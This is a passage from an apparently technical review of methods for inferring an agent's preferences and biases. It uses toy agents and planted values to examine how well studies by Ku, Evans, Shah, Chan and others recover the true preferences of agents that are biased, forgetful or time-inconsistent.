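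The most useful experiment for designing a recovery test examined how changing the programming language affects the ranking of strings by estimated complexity. In *An additively optimal interpreter for approximating Kolmogorov prefix complexity*, Leyva-Acosta, Acuña Yeomans and Hernandez-Quiroz (2024) wrote a small language with loops, conditions and arithmetic, and proved it optimal in the sense of the invariance theorem. They ran all 2.2 trillion programs of up to 40 bits, which produced only 145 different strings. Over all strings of up to six bits, the ranking had a correlation of 0.85 with the one from Turing machines. Among strings of the same length, the correlation was 0.0, so the high overall figure reflected only that longer strings were mostly more complex in both systems.

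Within the new language, ranking strings by how often they appeared agreed closely with ranking them by the shortest program found, with correlations of about 0.92 even among strings of the same length. The disagreement therefore came from the change of language or machine. This is a problem for a recovery test, because rival explanations of one agent will often have similar lengths.

For a toy agent, the experimenter can avoid uncomputability by using a programming language without loops. As Vitányi explains, one can approach Kolmogorov complexity from above by running all programs up to a certain length for longer and longer, and keeping the shortest one that outputs the object. But nobody can tell in general when to stop, because a shorter program that is still running might yet output the object. Without loops every program halts, so a search through the short programs is certain to find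 the shortest one that outputs the object. Such a language is enough to describe simple behavior, such as how somebody chooses lunch. However, it cannot interpret all other languages, so the invariance theorem no longer applies. The experimenter should therefore fix the language before seeing any results, repeat the test in at least one other language, and count an answer that changes as undecided.

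### A finite list of decision algorithms

Ku defines a brain's decision algorithm as the best of all possible ones. If the search is limited to a finite list, the procedure returns the best candidate on that list, which is wrong if the planted algorithm is missing. Adding the planted algorithm by hand makes the test multiple choice, and with four candidates a random guess is right a quarter of the time. A fairer list would contain every program up to a certain length in the small language, so that nobody selects candidates with the answer in mind. It would still omit any bias that the language cannot express. *What are biases, anyway?* points out that the word covers many types of mathematical object, and that a given formalism may be unable to represent many of them.

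A list can also contain too many candidates that fit. Suppose an agent values cake at 6 and salad at 10, but doubles the value of cake when cake is in sight. It then takes cake when cake is in sight (12 against 10) and salad otherwise. Suppose the list contains every pair of whole-number utilities from 0 to 15, combined with the correct bias. Of these 256 candidates, 49 produce the agent's choices, namely all those in which salad is worth more than cake but less than twice as much. If larger numbers take more bits to write, the procedure will return 2 for cake and 3 for salad. The choices contain too little information to recover 6 and 10, so the experimenter should check only whether the procedure ranks salad above cake and finds the doubling.

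### A brain with a few cells

The cake-and-salad agent can run on three on-off cells. The first is lit while cake is in sight, the second copies the first a moment later, and the third copies the second. The agent takes cake if the third cell is lit and salad if it is dark. Three cells give the brain eight states, and the decision algorithm needs four, one for each combination of belief (cake is in sight or not) and choice (cake or salad). That makes 4⁸ = 65,536 possible maps from brain states to algorithm states, which a computer can check almost instantly. A ten-cell brain would have 4¹⁰²⁴ (about 3 × 10⁶¹⁶) possible maps.

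One shortcut uses the rule that both routes from a brain state to a decision must agree. Once the experimenter has translated a brain state, this rule determines the translation of the next state. If the cake stays where it is, four of the three-cell brain's eight states never follow any other state. Choosing translations for those four determines the rest, which leaves at most 4⁴ = 256 maps. In a ten-cell chain of the same design, 512 states follow no other, so about 2 × 10³⁰⁸ maps still remain.

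A much stronger restriction lets each part of the decision state depend on only one cell. The belief about cake could then match any of ten cells, lit or dark, and so could the choice of dish, which makes 20 × 20 = 400 maps. However, this assumes that a brain stores each belief in one place, and how a brain stores beliefs is part of what the specification is supposed to determine.

### A sample of continuations

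A very small agent may have few enough continuations for a computer to simulate them all. If it receives one on-off signal per step, there are 1,024 possible continuations over ten steps and about a trillion over forty.

Sampling can miss the continuations that matter most, because they may be rare. Suppose that one continuation in a thousand includes careful reflection, and that each of these gets a thousand times the weight of an ordinary one because it satisfies the agent's higher-order preferences so much better. In the full calculation, the reflective continuations make up half of the total weight. A random sample of 100 has a 90% chance of containing none, which makes their estimated share zero. If it contains one, their estimated share is 91%. The experimenter could deliberately sample reflective continuations more often and correct the weights afterwards, but would have to know beforehand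 where to find them. With a small agent, the experimenter can at least compare the sampled answer with the exact one and measure the error.

### Four explanations of the same lunch

How the criteria interact is easiest to see with the cake-and-salad agent. Its choices have at least four explanations:

- The planted explanation has fixed utilities of 6 for cake and 10 for salad, and a planner that doubles cake when cake is in sight.
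- The sight-dependent explanation has no bias. Cake is worth 12 in sight and 6 out of sight, and salad is worth 10.
- The negated explanation has utilities of −6 for cake and −10 for salad, and a planner that doubles cake in sight and then picks the lowest number.
- The lookup table lists what the agent does in each situation and contains no utilities.

For example, suppose each dish, number, condition and operation counts as one symbol. The planted explanation, "cake, 6, salad, 10, if in sight, double, cake, highest", is then eight symbols long. The lookup table goes through the situations in a fixed order and uses one symbol for each. The rationality score is the share of situations in which the agent takes the best available dish by the explanation's own utilities.

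Two dishes give only two situations, so the table below also shows a version that adds bread (planted at 3) and olives (planted at 1). The agent then faces 18 situations, which cover every menu of two or more dishes. Each menu that includes cake appears twice, once with the cake in sight and once with it out of sight.

| Explanation | Symbols, two dishes | Symbols, four dishes | Rational choices, two dishes | Rational choices, four dishes |
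|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | 8 | 12 | 50% | 78% |
| Sight-dependent | 7 | 11 | 100% | 100% |
| Negated | 10 | 16 | 50% | 6% |
| Lookup table | 2 | 18 | none | none |

The lookup table is by far the shortest explanation with two dishes but the longest with four. With two dishes, selecting by length alone would therefore imply that the agent has no values. The negated explanation is also as rational as the planted one with two dishes, because the doubling happens to lead its minimising planner to the better dish when cake is in sight. With four dishes, its planner is right in only one of 18 situations. Adding two dishes is thus enough for length to count against the table and for charity to count against the negated utilities.

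Adding more dishes does not rule out the sight-dependent explanation, which is shorter than the planted one. It also treats the agent as perfectly rational, so any reward for rationality increases its lead. The procedure therefore returns a taste for visible cake instead of the bias the experimenter planted.

A small change to the language can affect which explanation wins. If the language has a single word for a planner that doubles whatever is in sight, then with four dishes the planted explanation takes 10 symbols, one fewer than the sight-dependent one. Let the overall score be w times the share of rational choices, minus the number of symbols. The planted explanation loses 4/18 of w for its four irrational choices and gains one point for being shorter, so it wins only if w is below 4.5. If utility functions may also use the new word, both explanations take 10 symbols, and the sight-dependent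 one wins for any positive w.

*Toy model of preference bias and extra information* describes a similar pair, both bidders in a chocolate auction. The first values a favourite kind at €40 and the other at €30. Before naming the chocolate, the announcer mentions either 60 or 0, which pushes the bid up or down by €10. This is anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull a judgement towards it. The second bidder is "rational" and gets satisfaction from naming prices close to the number. Few people would accept this second account as a description of anchoring in humans, but a rule that rewards rationality favours it.

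### Adding a higher-order preference

Ku's specification can also use the agent's preferences about how to decide, which this comparison leaves out. Suppose the experimenter also gives the agent a wish to choose as though nothing were in sight. A fourth brain cell can carry this wish. It lights up when the agent reviews how it decides and stays lit, and the doubling stops once it is lit. The brain now has 16 states. The decision algorithm must also record whether sight counts, which gives it 8 states. The number of possible maps from brain states to decision states therefore rises from 65,536 to 8¹⁶, or about 281 trillion.

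The procedure would start, as before, by choosing a decision algorithm. It may well choose the sight-dependent first-order utilities again. For the higher-order utilities, the principle of charity now supports the planted answer, because the review that turns off the doubling is rational if the agent wants to disregard what is in sight, but a mistake if it wants sight to count.

Next, the procedure simulates the agent's continuations. If the agent reviews how it decides, it ends up ranking salad above cake whether or not cake is in sight. If it never does, it still ranks cake first when it sees cake. With the weights from the earlier smoker example, a continuation with a review scores 0.9 for optimality and 0.9 for identity, and one without a review scores 0.2 and 1.0. If 30% of continuations include a review, their combined weight is 0.243, against 0.14 for the others, which gives them 63%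 of the total. The procedure therefore ranks salad above cake in both situations, which matches the planted values. It does not recover the numbers 6 and 10, because the 2019 version only ranks outcomes.

The procedure thus reaches the planted order even though it started by misreading the bias as a taste. This fits Ku's view, in the comments on *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong*, that conscious desires and first-order views don't matter much unless the standards we implicitly appeal to when reflecting endorse them. With these weights, however, the recovery fails if fewer than about 20% of the continuations include a review. It also depends on how the experimenter words the higher-order preference. If the agent wants only that the value of cake not depend on sight, fixing that value at 12 satisfies the preference as well as fixing it at 6 does, and at 12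 the agent ranks cake above salad.

If the agent had no higher-order preferences, the procedure would probably return the sight-dependent utilities. Whether that would be an error is debatable, because the experimenter calls the doubling a bias but nothing in the agent marks it as one. A recovery test of Ku's specification should therefore use agents whose own standards determine whether the doubling is a bias.

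An agent's actions can also show its standards. *Beyond algorithmic equivalence* considers an agent that stops its future self from seeing an anchor whenever it knows the anchor will affect it. That makes it reasonable to class the effect as a bias. The lunch agent could have the option of covering the cake before choosing. Under the planted utilities, covering the cake replaces a dish worth 6 with one worth 10, a gain of 4. Under the sight-dependent utilities, the replaced dish is worth 12, so covering the cake loses 2. If the agent covers the cake, the sight-dependent explanation needs an additional bias to account for that choice.

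### The agents a fair test needs

A test made up only of agents like this one would be too easy, because the experimenter would know which bias to put on the list. Somebody else should write some of the agents and give them biases that are not on the list. For example, one agent might overvalue whatever it ate last, while the list covers only the effects of sight. The procedure should then report that no candidate fits well. It cannot do this if it always returns its best candidate, so the experimenter has to set a minimum fit in advance and have the procedure return nothing when no candidate reaches it.

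Some agents should have no values at all. The simplest is a table that the experimenter fills in at random, with one choice for each menu. Suppose that cake is always out of sight. With two dishes, every such table looks perfectly rational, because there is only one menu and either choice fits some ranking. With three dishes, six of the 24 possible tables match a ranking. With four, only 24 of the 20,736 possible tables do, or one in 864. A procedure that finds values in many random four-dish tables is therefore attributing values that the agents don't have. The same result with two or three dishes would be little evidence of this error.

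The test also needs pairs of agents that behave identically and differ only internally. One lunch agent could store 6 for cake and double it in a separate cell, while its twin stores both 6 and 12 and looks up the one that applies. *Anchoring vs Taste* describes a more structured agent, with one part that models the question and another that puts a price on the answer. In the anchoring version, the modelling part passes on only the question of what a bar of chocolate is worth, and the anchor reaches the pricing part separately. In the taste version, the modelling part also passes on whether the chocolate contains nuts. The price is £1 or £3 in both versions. Even with this internal difference, the post needs an explicit normative assumption to call anchoring a bias and nuts a preference. The experimenter should write down such an assumption for every pair before running the procedure, because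 without one there is no correct answer to compare the result with.

Borderline cases are worth including, but not in the main score. *Three anchorings* describes three situations in which chocolates differ by one detail and fetch different prices. The price difference is clearly a bias in one situation, debatable in another and clearly a preference in the third. Assigning a "correct" answer to a debatable case would only test whether the procedure's output matches the experimenter's opinion.

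Tests of Ku's specification should include pairs of agents with the same first-order choices but opposite higher-order preferences. For example, one lunch agent wants to ignore what is in sight, while the other wants to be spontaneous and is glad that the sight of cake sways it. The procedure should rank salad first for the former and keep the sight-dependent ranking for the latter. If it ranks salad first for both, it is removing a bias that the experimenter disapproves of, regardless of what the agent wants.

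## How are preferences inferred from ignorant and time-inconsistent agents?

A recovery test needs agents with exactly specified errors. Evans and colleagues specified two common human failings: acting on false beliefs and *time inconsistency*, which means making plans and later abandoning them without having learned anything new. They also built a method that estimates an agent's utilities, beliefs and biases together from its path through a small town. Unlike Ku's specification, the method uses only behaviour. It can find only the biases already included in its model.

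### A preference that reverses with time

The time inconsistency comes from *hyperbolic discounting*. An outcome with utility U that is d steps away is worth U/(1 + kd) now, where k sets how impatient the agent is.

Suppose k is 1 and each step is a day. Offered $100 now or $110 tomorrow, the agent compares 100 with 110/2 = 55 and takes the $100. If both payments are 30 days further off, it compares 100/31 = 3.23 with 110/32 = 3.44 and prefers to wait for the $110. Nine days before the $100 is due, both options have a discounted value of 10. After that, the agent prefers the $100 again, although the offer hasn't changed.

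An exponential discounter multiplies a reward's value by the same factor for each day of delay. With a daily factor of 0.95, the $110 is always worth 4.5% more than the $100, and with a factor of 0.9 it is always worth 1% less, so neither agent ever changes its mind. In slides for a talk on the paper, Evans and colleagues note that any discounting other than exponential makes an agent time-inconsistent. Their example is a person who goes to bed wanting to get up early but wants to sleep in the next morning.

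### Naive and Sophisticated planners

An agent that plans several steps ahead must also predict what it will do later. A *Naive* agent assumes its future self will weigh the options as it does now. A *Sophisticated* agent predicts its future choices correctly, including the ones it would now like to prevent.

Both agents are noisily rational, so they choose action a with probability proportional to exp(β × EU). The expected utility of taking a in state s at delay d is

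EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)],

where s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the agent expects to take there, and E is an average over the possibilities. To predict a′, the Naive agent uses its choice rule with a delay of d + 1, and the Sophisticated agent uses it with a delay of 0. When either agent acts, the delay is 0, so only the Sophisticated agent's predictions come true.

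The paper's main example is a grid of streets with two branches of a donut store, D1 and D2, and a vegetarian cafe. The shortest route to the cafe passes D2, and a longer route avoids it. The routes below follow the paper, but the numbers are invented. Donuts are worth 10 and the cafe 18, k is 1, there is almost no noise, and walking has no penalty apart from the delay.

| Destination | Steps from the start | Value seen from the start | Steps from the corner by D2 | Value seen from that corner |
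|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donut store D1 | 6 | 1.43 | – | – |
| Donut store D2 | 7 | 1.25 | 1 | 5.00 |
| Cafe, short way | 9 | 1.80 | 3 | 4.50 |
| Cafe, long way | 11 | 1.50 | – | – |

Alice is Naive. She sets off for the cafe by the short way because it has the highest value from the start, 1.80. When she imagines reaching the corner by D2, she still discounts as if she were at the start, so she compares 1.25 with 1.80 and expects to walk on. Once there, she compares 5 with 4.5 and goes in for a donut. Her walk is inefficient whichever place she prefers, because she never reaches the cafe and could have had a donut sooner at D1.

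Beth is Sophisticated and has the same utilities. She compares 5 with 4.5 in advance and realises that she would end up with a donut if she went the short way, so she takes the long way to the cafe. If there were no long way, she would go straight to D1, which is closer than D2. If the cafe were worth more than 20, she could safely take the short way, because she would know that she would resist the donuts.

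### Working back from the path

An observer who sees only the path has to find the settings that could have produced it. Evans and colleagues describe an agent by five components, written together as θ:

- its initial beliefs about the world, such as which places are open
- its utility function
- its type, which is Naive, Sophisticated or free of discounting
- its discount rate k
- its noise parameter β.

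Bayes' theorem then gives the joint posterior,

P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) × P(θ).

Each component starts with a uniform prior over a limited range, independent of the others. The agent updates its beliefs correctly when it observes something, so its ignorance comes only from poor initial beliefs.

Evans and colleagues wrote the agents in WebPPL, a programming language that can infer the likely causes of a random process from its results. They divided each continuous range into a grid and computed the posterior over the grid exactly. This approach suits small worlds, but ten grid values for each of two beliefs, three utilities, k and β already give 21 million combinations across the three agent types.

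In the invented town, suppose the observer knows Alice's type, her k and the value of donuts. Since she sets off for the cafe, it must be worth more than 14.3 to her, and since she then stops at D2, it must be worth less than 20. The observer therefore learns that she prefers the cafe, and roughly by how much, even though she ended up at a donut store. The main rival explanation is noise. An agent that did not discount would choose 10 over 18 at the corner about 0.03% of the time with β at 1, but 31% of the time with β at 0.1. In the paper, too, the posterior for this path allows either a Naive agent or a very noisy one.

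Beth's detour narrows the value of the cafe to between 17.1 and 20. If the observer does not know the discount rate k, the range widens, because a k of 2 allows values from 17.7 to 23.3. In the paper's posterior, the inferred value of the cafe also depends on the discount rate. An agent that cares little for the cafe would go directly for donuts at any discount rate, while one that likes it very much would take the detour only if its discount rate were high.

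If an agent can have false beliefs, the same path can also be explained by quite different values. Suppose the long way passes a noodle shop that is closed. Beth's path then also fits an agent that wanted noodles, thought the shop was open, and settled for the cafe. If the agent does not expect the shop to be open, its liking for noodles has no effect on the walk, so the walk provides no evidence about whether it likes them. A second walk from the same place would help distinguish Beth from the agent that wanted noodles. That agent has now seen that the shop is closed and has no reason to go the long way again, but Beth still has to avoid D2.

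In the paper's last example, the agent goes to the donut store in two of three episodes and makes Beth's detour to the cafe in the third. The posterior probability that it prefers the cafe is still 0.59 (95% interval ±0.05). A model without time inconsistency infers a preference for donuts and has to treat the detour as noise, which makes its predictions of future choices very uncertain.

The figure of 0.59 depends on the prior for noise, and rises when high noise is considered less likely beforehand. To illustrate with invented likelihoods, suppose a tempted cafe lover would follow each of the three paths with probability 0.6, while an unbiased donut lover would make each donut trip with probability 0.9 and the detour, by accident, with probability 0.15. With equal priors, the posterior probability that the agent is a cafe lover is 64%. If less noise reduces the probability of an accidental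 detour to 0.05, the posterior rises to 84%. One detour can therefore outweigh two donut trips if the observer thinks such a detour is rarely an accident.

### Comparing the inferences with human judgement

Evans and colleagues tested these inferences on people in three experiments. In the first, 120 subjects saw either Alice's path or Beth's. They knew that the agent had accurate beliefs, and they had already watched it go to the cafe twice. They rated the four most common explanations from a pilot study on a scale of 1 to 3. The highest-rated explanation was giving in to temptation for Alice and avoiding temptation for Beth. Wanting variety, liking long walks and simply preferring donuts all scored lower.

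In the second experiment, 31 subjects explained Alice's path and 40 explained Beth's in their own words. They had seen no earlier episodes and did not know whether the agent's beliefs were accurate. The model could represent most of their explanations. One subject thought the agent had not known about the closer donut store, which the model expresses as a belief below 0.15 that D1 is open. Another thought the agent had been heading for the noodle shop and found it closed, which corresponds to a belief above 0.85 that the shop is open.

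The model and the subjects agreed on the three most plausible explanations for each path, and both favoured false beliefs and plain preferences over time inconsistency. The model did so because temptation explains the paths only for a narrow range of utilities. In the invented town, if the cafe could be worth anything from 0 to 40, only 14% of that range would produce Alice's path and 7% would produce Beth's.

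In the third experiment, 50 subjects saw the three episodes and said which place they thought the agent preferred. The cafe was chosen by 54%, which the paper compares with the model's 59%. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because 54% is only 27 people, and coin tosses would give at least that many about a third of the time. The paper reports a 95% interval of ±7 percentage points, which includes an even split, and the usual interval for 50 independent yes-or-no answers would be wider, at about ±14. The two percentages also measure different things. If every subject had been 59% confident in the cafe and named the likelier option, all 50 would have chosen it. The result does show that many people do not simply infer that an agent prefers what it chose most often.

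In *AI Researcher Owain Evans*, a summary of the project for its funder, the Future of Life Institute, Kumar (2016) says the algorithm learned preferences accurately in these scenarios. The summary makes it easy to overlook that accuracy was measured against human judges, not planted values. Kumar explains that the researchers used people as a "gold-standard" because preference-learning algorithms were still primitive. The paper gives no planted utilities for the agent in the three episodes, so readers cannot tell whether 59%, 54% or a confident preference for donuts would have been correct.

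Evans and colleagues named two priorities for further work, one of which was to develop alternatives to human inferences as a standard for evaluating algorithms. Their model makes one such alternative straightforward. An experimenter could plant utilities of 10 for the donuts and 18 for the cafe, generate Alice's walk, and check how much probability the posterior gives to those numbers. Even with k known, one walk would only narrow the cafe's utility to between 14.3 and 20. Adding a second town, in which the cafe is four steps from the tempting corner and the donuts are two, would raise the lower limit to 16.7, because Alice would walk on to the cafe there. Chan and colleagues later ran tests with planted rewards.

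### More biases, and what counts as a preference

*Learning the Preferences of Bounded Agents*, another 2015 paper by Evans and co-authors, added biases to the same framework. As Kumar describes it, some of its agents evaluate plans by Monte Carlo simulation: they imagine a limited number of random futures and average the results. They can easily miss rare outcomes. If something happens in one future out of ten, an agent that runs ten simulations will miss it 35% of the time. Other agents are greedy or myopic, like the lunch walker who ignored everything beyond five blocks. A single concise model covered all of these agents.

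The workshop paper also included procrastination, and it showed that a method which assumes optimal planning can make arbitrarily bad mistakes. For example, suppose the effort of returning a parcel has a utility of −10, and the refund, which arrives a day later, has a utility of 24. With k at 1, a Naive agent values returning it today at −10 + 24/2 = 2, and returning it tomorrow at −10/2 + 24/3 = 3. It decides to wait until tomorrow, then makes the same calculation and puts it off again each day. An observer who assumes optimal planning sees that the agent never returns the parcel, and concludes that the refund is worth less to it than the effort. If both utilities were a thousand times larger, the agent would behave the same way, but the observer's error would be a thousand times larger.

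In the 2015 doctoral thesis *Bayesian computational models for inferring preferences*, Evans first considers which kind of preference to infer. Evans distinguishes actual preferences from informed ones, and basic preferences from those derived from them. Someone walking to a closed noodle shop has a basic preference for noodles and a derived preference for reaching the shop, and only the derived one should change when they learn that the shop is closed. An experimenter therefore has to decide whether the "correct" answer should contain basic or derived preferences.

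The thesis also covers goods whose value depends on what accompanies them. Someone with plenty of bread may choose cheese over more bread, and make the opposite choice when they have plenty of cheese. If a method gives each good a fixed value and adds the values up, these choices look inconsistent even though the person has no bias. Evans developed Bayesian inference for such combinations and compared it with empirical data in two applications. In a recovery test, an apparent bias can therefore result from an overly simple utility function as well as from a faulty planner.

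### Agents that forget

Unlike Alice and the noodle lover, who remember everything they see, the agents in *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) lose memories. Each agent starts in the corridor of a T-shaped maze. A room at the bottom contains an object, and the same object marks one of the two arms at the top. The agent gets a reward for reaching that arm, and a larger one for arriving early. After every step, each stored sighting of the object has a probability θ of vanishing. The agent infers what is probably true from the memories that remain and acts as well as it can on that basis.

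The planted quantity is θ, the decay rate of the agent's memory. When θ is 0, the agent takes one step down, sees the object and goes straight to the correct arm. At 0.4, it first looks several times. The extra looks are worthwhile because the memory of a single sighting lasts three steps 22% of the time, while at least one of three memories remains 52% of the time. At 0.7, the agent tends to forget on the way and go back to check. At 1, it skips the room and picks an arm at random.

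Zhu and colleagues set the agent's rate to each of eleven values from 0 to 1 and inferred it from the agent's moves. Their method keeps a set of candidate rates, simulates many possible memories for each, and raises the weight of the candidates that best predict the next move. After 100 steps, the average error was 0.0087, compared with 0.27 for always guessing 0.5. Most of the improvement came in the first 20 to 30 steps, or two to three runs through the maze. For an agent with a rate of 0.4, the method could not at first distinguish 0.4 from 0.6, because both rates often lead to the same moves.

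The method successfully recovers a bias in an agent whose values the observer already knows. It receives the reward function, the layout and rules of the maze, and the form of the memory process, and the true rate is always among the candidates. If the reward were also unknown, some agents would be impossible to tell apart. For example, an agent that forgets everything goes directly to a random arm, and so does an agent with a perfect memory that likes both arms equally. Zhu and colleagues consider their memory model probably too simple for realistic agents.

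### Agents that are still learning what they like

A person may also choose badly because they have not yet found out what they enjoy. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a film viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. In the paper's setting, the learner receives a reward after each action, but the observer sees only the actions. The paper proves results for every reward function that meets its assumptions. It contains no simulations, so no particular reward function was chosen in advance for the observer to recover.

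How much the observer can recover depends on how the learner behaves. A *no-regret* learner's average shortfall from the best action shrinks towards zero. For example, if the total shortfall after T lunches is at most √T, the average is at most 0.1 after 100 lunches and 0.01 after 10,000. The observer can then find the best action by guessing that it is whatever the learner did last. If rewards are between 0 and 1, the total shortfall from following these guesses is at most 1 more than the learner's own.

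No method can guarantee recovery of the other rewards from such a learner. For example, one diner may like only noodles and another may like every dish equally, yet both may order only noodles from the first day. Both are no-regret learners with identical behaviour, so any estimate will be wrong about at least one of them, and the error will not shrink with time. The percentage of attainable reward would still be perfect as long as noodles stayed on the menu.

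The observer can learn more if the learner converges on noisy rationality, because the learner then keeps trying every option. Abdel Sadek and colleagues estimate an action's reward as the logarithm of how often the learner has chosen it, divided by β, plus a constant. If a diner chooses the noodle bar 73% of the time and the van 27%, and β is 1, the estimates differ by 1. That matches the difference between true rewards of 2 and 1, although the rewards' absolute level remains unknown. In tasks with several states, the method recovers the long-run value of each action instead of the reward for each step.

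This is nearly the formula that Rawat and Rust warned against, because it fits any behaviour perfectly. The proof avoids this problem by assuming that the learner's choices approach noisy rationality about the true rewards, with a β that the observer knows. An agent with a lasting bias like Alice's would violate this assumption, and the formula would represent its bias as a preference.

The guarantee is also loose for finite data. If the learner's own errors add up to at most √t after t lunches, the bound for this diner after 10,000 lunches allows each estimate to be off by about 0.4, with 95% confidence. That is barely accurate enough to establish which place the diner prefers. Ordinary sampling error would be closer to 0.01, so estimates in a simulation would probably be much more accurate than the theorem guarantees. The bound is looser for actions that the learner seldom takes, and it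 does not apply until the learner has tried every action at least once.

### Agents whose foresight depends on the situation

The lunch walker always looked five blocks ahead, whereas *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) lets the planning depth change with the situation. The paper extends adversarial IRL, which adjusts a reward function and a policy until a classifier cannot reliably distinguish the policy's actions from the person's. The standard version assumes that people add up reward over the whole future. The data came from 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 driving on a simulated highway.

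The new method trains several policies on one shared reward. In the crossing task, each policy counts rewards explicitly over 2, 3, 5 or 10 steps and uses a learned estimate for later rewards. A *router* then sets how much weight each policy gets in each situation. On unseen episodes, the method predicted 64.7% of pedestrians' actions and 71.8% of drivers' actions, compared with 54.9% and 62.9% for the standard version. A program that imitated people without inferring any reward did better than both, at 68.9% and 79.4%, so accurate prediction is again poor evidence that a method has found somebody's values.

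Kim and colleagues tested recovery only for the router. For each participant, they used the fitted model as a synthetic agent with known planning depths, generated behaviour on the same maps or traffic scenarios, and fitted a new router to it. One quantity they tried to recover was the *depth shift*, the difference in average planning depth between dangerous and safe situations. The rank correlation between true and recovered shifts across participants was 0.90 in the crossing task and between 0.72 and 0.84 in three training runs of the highway task. A broader measure of how much depth varied with the situation was harder to recover, with a correlation of 0.59 for pedestrians.

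Kim and colleagues also simulated agents whose planning depth did not depend on the situation, so the correct answer was zero. The new router still estimated a median shift of 0.18 steps in the crossing task, compared with 0.73 for the original agents. For the broader measure it returned 0.25, compared with 0.43, so more than half of the usual value could appear even when depth did not vary. This affects the paper's finding that real people with more variable depth reported less anxiety (a correlation of −0.30). The agents with no variation gave a correlation of −0.24, so a correlation of about this size could come from people's average planning depths alone.

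The reward and the policies stayed fixed throughout the test, so it measured how well the method recovers foresight, not values. The learned reward did correlate with the one from the standard method, at about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers, but both methods could still be wrong. Kim and colleagues add that if people only become more erratic near a car, the router may misclassify this as a change in depth. They suggest running the procedure on independently generated agents to separate the two. If the experimenter also wrote those agents' rewards, the same run could compare the learned reward with the true one.

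## How much accuracy is lost when the agent's bias is unknown or wrongly assumed?

Evans and colleagues' observer could explain Alice's walk by temptation because its model already included hyperbolic discounting. An observer of an unfamiliar agent may leave out the agent's bias or assume the wrong one. Two studies measured the resulting loss of accuracy by giving simulated agents a known reward function and a known bias, then varying the information about the bias available to the inference method. Shah and colleagues (2019) had a neural network learn the bias from data, while Chan and colleagues (2021) compared correct and incorrect assumptions about it. Later researchers have worked out how much error in these assumptions inference can tolerate, and have built methods that assume less.

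### Learning the bias from behaviour

Shah and colleagues simulated six planners: an optimal one, the Naive and Sophisticated discounters, a myopic one, an overconfident one that overestimates the chance of each move's most likely outcome, and an underconfident one that underestimates it. They ran each planner with and without noise, for a total of twelve agents. Every maze had seven squares with rewards or penalties.

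The inference method modeled the agent's planner with a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers imitate repeated Bellman updates. The network takes a map and a set of rewards and returns a policy. To match that policy to the observed one, the researchers could adjust the rewards, the planner, or both.

They assumed a bias by training the network to imitate an optimal or noisily rational planner before inferring any rewards. They learned the bias in one of two ways. In the first, 7,000 of the 8,000 tasks came with their true rewards, so the network could learn from those how the agent plans and then infer the rewards in the other 1,000. In the second, no rewards were known, and they started with a network trained on simulated optimal behaviour, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the biased agent. Because they used the same network throughout, differences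 between the results came from the assumptions and not from the quality of the planner.

The table gives the percentage of attainable reward, averaged over agents, and how often each method predicted the agent's next move in mazes with the same rewards but different walls. In the last row, a nearly exact planning calculation replaces the network.

| Method | Six agents without noise | Six agents with noise | All twelve | Moves predicted |
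|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume optimality | 87% | 47% | 67.0% | 59% |
| Assume noisy rationality | 75% | 85% | 79.7% | 59% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% | 89.5% | 60% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting from a rational planner | 87% | 86% | 86.4% | 61% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, with no rational start | 3% | 3% | 2.6% | 69% |
| Assume optimality, nearly exact planning | 96% | 48% | 71.9% | 24% |

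Both learning procedures with a sensible starting point did better on average than either fixed assumption, mostly because they coped better with noise. When an agent had no noise, treating it as optimal lost very little accuracy, even if the agent was biased. The network recovered 87.5% for the Sophisticated agent and 88.0% for the underconfident one, compared with 87.3% for the optimal agent. When an agent was noisy, the same assumption could fail badly. Under it, the network recovered only 8.5% for the noisily rational agent and 7.0% for the noisy overconfident one.

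Systematic biases can still reduce accuracy. Finding the best square is enough for a high score in these mazes, and most of the biased agents eventually went there. The myopic agent often did not, because it could see only nearby rewards. With nearly exact planning, assuming the agent was optimal recovered 87.5% for the myopic agent and at least 96% for every other agent without noise.

On six of the twelve agents, including the optimal one, the procedure that was given the true rewards in most tasks scored lower than the one that started from a rational planner. Shah and colleagues think this is because most of their agents were close to optimal, so a rational starting point was already a good guess. True rewards would also be hard to obtain for human subjects.

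### What the neural network cost

For the optimal agent, nearly exact planning recovered 98.1% of attainable reward, while the learning procedure with known rewards recovered 86.9%. The paper's text gives 86.2% for the other learning procedure, but its full results list that figure under a variant that adjusts the planner and the rewards in turn. The procedure as the paper defines it adjusts them together, and it recovered 88.5%. Whichever figure is correct, using the network reduced the reward recovered by roughly ten percentage points.

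Part of the loss may come from the network's planning, which ran for only ten rounds of updates. Each round passes information about a reward to neighbouring squares, so a reward on the far side of a 14-by-14 maze might not affect the agent's predicted first move.

Shah and colleagues conclude that the accuracy lost to imprecise planning is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias. Their results support this for agents without noise, where nearly exact planning did better than the procedure with known rewards in all six cases. Over all twelve agents, however, nearly exact planning averaged only 71.9%, lower than imprecise planning that had learned from the agent, because it assumed optimality and failed on most of the noisy agents. The study did not test an exact planner with the right noise and bias, which would probably have done best.

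### Good predictions with the wrong values

The procedure with no rational start predicted moves better than any other method for all twelve agents, with 62% to 73% accuracy, but the rewards it inferred led to only 2.6% of the attainable reward. Nearly exact planning, by contrast, recovered almost all of the attainable reward for the optimal agent but predicted only 25.7% of its moves, hardly better than guessing among the five available. Shah and colleagues point out that several moves are often equally good, which makes high accuracy difficult, but this does not explain why the other methods predicted moves so much better in the same mazes.

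Without a rational start, the network can model the agent as minimising the negative of its rewards, like the negated explanation of the cake-and-salad agent. But the results suggest that the rewards were not simply reversed, because a planner given the negative of the true rewards would head for the worst square and score far below zero, and these scores were close to zero. The procedure also scored exactly 2.6% for every agent. Perhaps the network learned to predict moves while hardly using the rewards, which would leave the rewards close to their initial values.

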